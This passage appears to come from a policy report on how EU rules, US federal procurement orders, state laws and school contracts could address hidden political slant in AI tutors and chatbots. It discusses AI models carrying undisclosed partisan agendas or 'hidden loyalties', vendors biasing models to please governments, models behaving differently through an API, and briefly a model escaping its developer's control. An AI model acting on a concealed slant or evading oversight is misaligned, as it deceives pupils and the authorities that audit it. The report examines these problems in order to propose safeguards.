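The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, do not classify tutoring systems that give personalised feedback and guidance as high-risk. They do classify as high-risk a system that marks work counting towards a final grade, and a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help teachers decide grades, even if its main job is to support learning.

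This reading is open to dispute. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the Act's category of evaluating learning outcomes includes evaluation that steers the learning process. A tutor that judges each answer to choose the next exercise arguably does this. The European Commission's guidelines limit the category to assessments that feed into a final decision about a pupil's education or career, but they are a draft and could change.

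A high-risk label would do little about slanted lessons anyway. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes the duty on bias as covering biases that could affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. An essay marker that gave lower grades to supporters of one party might well breach that duty. The Ellery lesson probably would not, because it treats every pupil alike and the dockers are not its users. EU treaties also leave the content of teaching to member states, so a rule on balanced lessons would more naturally come from a national government, which may be the source of the slant.

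The election rules have a different gap, because they classify a system by the purpose its provider states, whether or not it changes any votes. A chatbot that a party builds to win support for its candidate is high-risk, as is an app that matches voters with parties, but a politically neutral chatbot that tells voters where and when to vote on behalf of the election authorities is not. This test is least likely to catch hidden agendas, since a provider that secretly slanted a homework helper towards one party would hardly list that among its purposes.

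The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already on it. In response to one member state's concerns about AI-driven personalised learning, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that systems for independent learning do not meet this threshold in most cases. It cited limited evidence of harm and no known incidents. Its main source for incidents was an OECD database with 3,791 entries for the 17 months to May 2025, drawn mostly from media coverage. Media coverage is a reasonable way to count crashes and scams, but a slant that users don't notice will rarely make the news, so the absence of known incidents is weak evidence that AI tutors are free of it.

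The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses in education until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An AI exam marker sold only to private schools in November 2027 might never have to comply if its design never changed significantly. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

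The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office strong powers over the companies it supervises directly. It can inspect their premises, order them to explain their systems and keep data, and appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses may face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. An investigator with these powers could probably establish whether a published prompt was genuine. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which does not require an AI's history lessons to be balanced.

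### The American order on neutral AI

The United States has addressed political slant more directly, through its rules for buying AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

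The second principle comes close to banning hidden agendas, since it covers judgements that are both deliberate and undisclosed. A vendor can comply by revealing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If the vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

Detailed guidance followed on 11 December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that needs more assurance can also ask for:

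- the system prompt, especially any instructions for questions where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics
- any changes that a reseller has made to the developer's model
- any changes made to comply with another government's rules

The last item would expose a model adjusted to meet China's registration rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory across the department. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. It does not bind school districts, which are not federal agencies.

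There is a good case for the order. A government is entitled to know what it is buying, and this one has not imposed its rules on the private market. Some of the failures the order cites were plain inaccuracies, such as a model changing the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images. The disclosures would be useful to buyers of any political persuasion.

The objection is that a government that defines neutrality can impose a slant of its own. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI, and it counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* complains that it is unclear what freedom from such dogmas means in practice. Suppose a vendor, to be safe, trains its model to avoid the idea of systemic racism. Asked why Black American families own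 less property than white ones, the model might leave out the lending rules that once kept many of them from buying homes. Every sentence of its answer could still be true. No official would have asked for the omission, and the vendor would have no reason to disclose it.

The guidance reduces this risk somewhat. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the guidance reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. But the order remains in force, and neither document explains how to decide whether a judgement is ideological.

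Enforcement is another weakness. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. Dillingham and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, because the agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has little incentive to look for bias in its own favour. AI companies compete for executive branch contracts, including four Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, and may bias their models to please the branch without being told to. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent team of evaluators that reports to it.

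Disclosure, one of the order's two main tools, lets outsiders judge a model by their own standards, so it is useful whoever is in power. The other, the threat of cancelling a contract over "ideological" answers, depends much more on who defines "ideological", and a later government could define it just as selectively in the other direction.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but they address severe dangers and are unlikely to apply to a slanted lesson. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

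New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach and take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor might find a secret loyalty if it led a model to assist an attack, but would have little reason to check how the same model describes a strike.

### Terms a school authority could require

A school authority that wants balanced lessons will have to rely mainly on its contracts. The American guidance is a useful starting point, since most of its disclosures would suit an AI tutor as well as a government chatbot. A single school may not have the bargaining power to get them. The Office of Management and Budget also acknowledges that resellers may not have the information, because much of it belongs to the developer. A ministry or a group of districts that buys together has a better chance of getting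 these disclosures.

The authority should publish what it receives. A contract binds the supplier, so it does not stop a ministry from writing a slanted instruction itself. But parents and journalists could spot that instruction if the contract required it to be published.

| Contract term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The supplier names the underlying model and any changes made to satisfy a government. | A school could buy a homework app built on a Chinese model without knowing it. |
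| The supplier discloses every standing instruction, including other companies', and lets an auditor check them against what the software sends. | The line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from its published prompts. |
| The supplier tests the product that pupils use with matched questions, in every teaching language, and shares the answers. | Models behave differently through an API, and answers about China change with the language. |
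| The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, instructions or search sources, and the authority may test again. | ChatGPT-5's behaviour changed within two months under the same name. |
| The supplier keeps conversations, with names removed, for outside researchers to sample. | A teacher who reads one answer in 20 is unlikely to see a pattern. |
| The authority appoints an auditor with no stake in the product. | In El Salvador, the partners developing the tutor were also to set up its auditing. |
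| The supplier corrects a confirmed slant by a deadline, in every version it sells, or pays the cost of replacing the product. | xAI's first remedy for Grok 4's searches was a new instruction that may not have reached businesses using their own prompts. |
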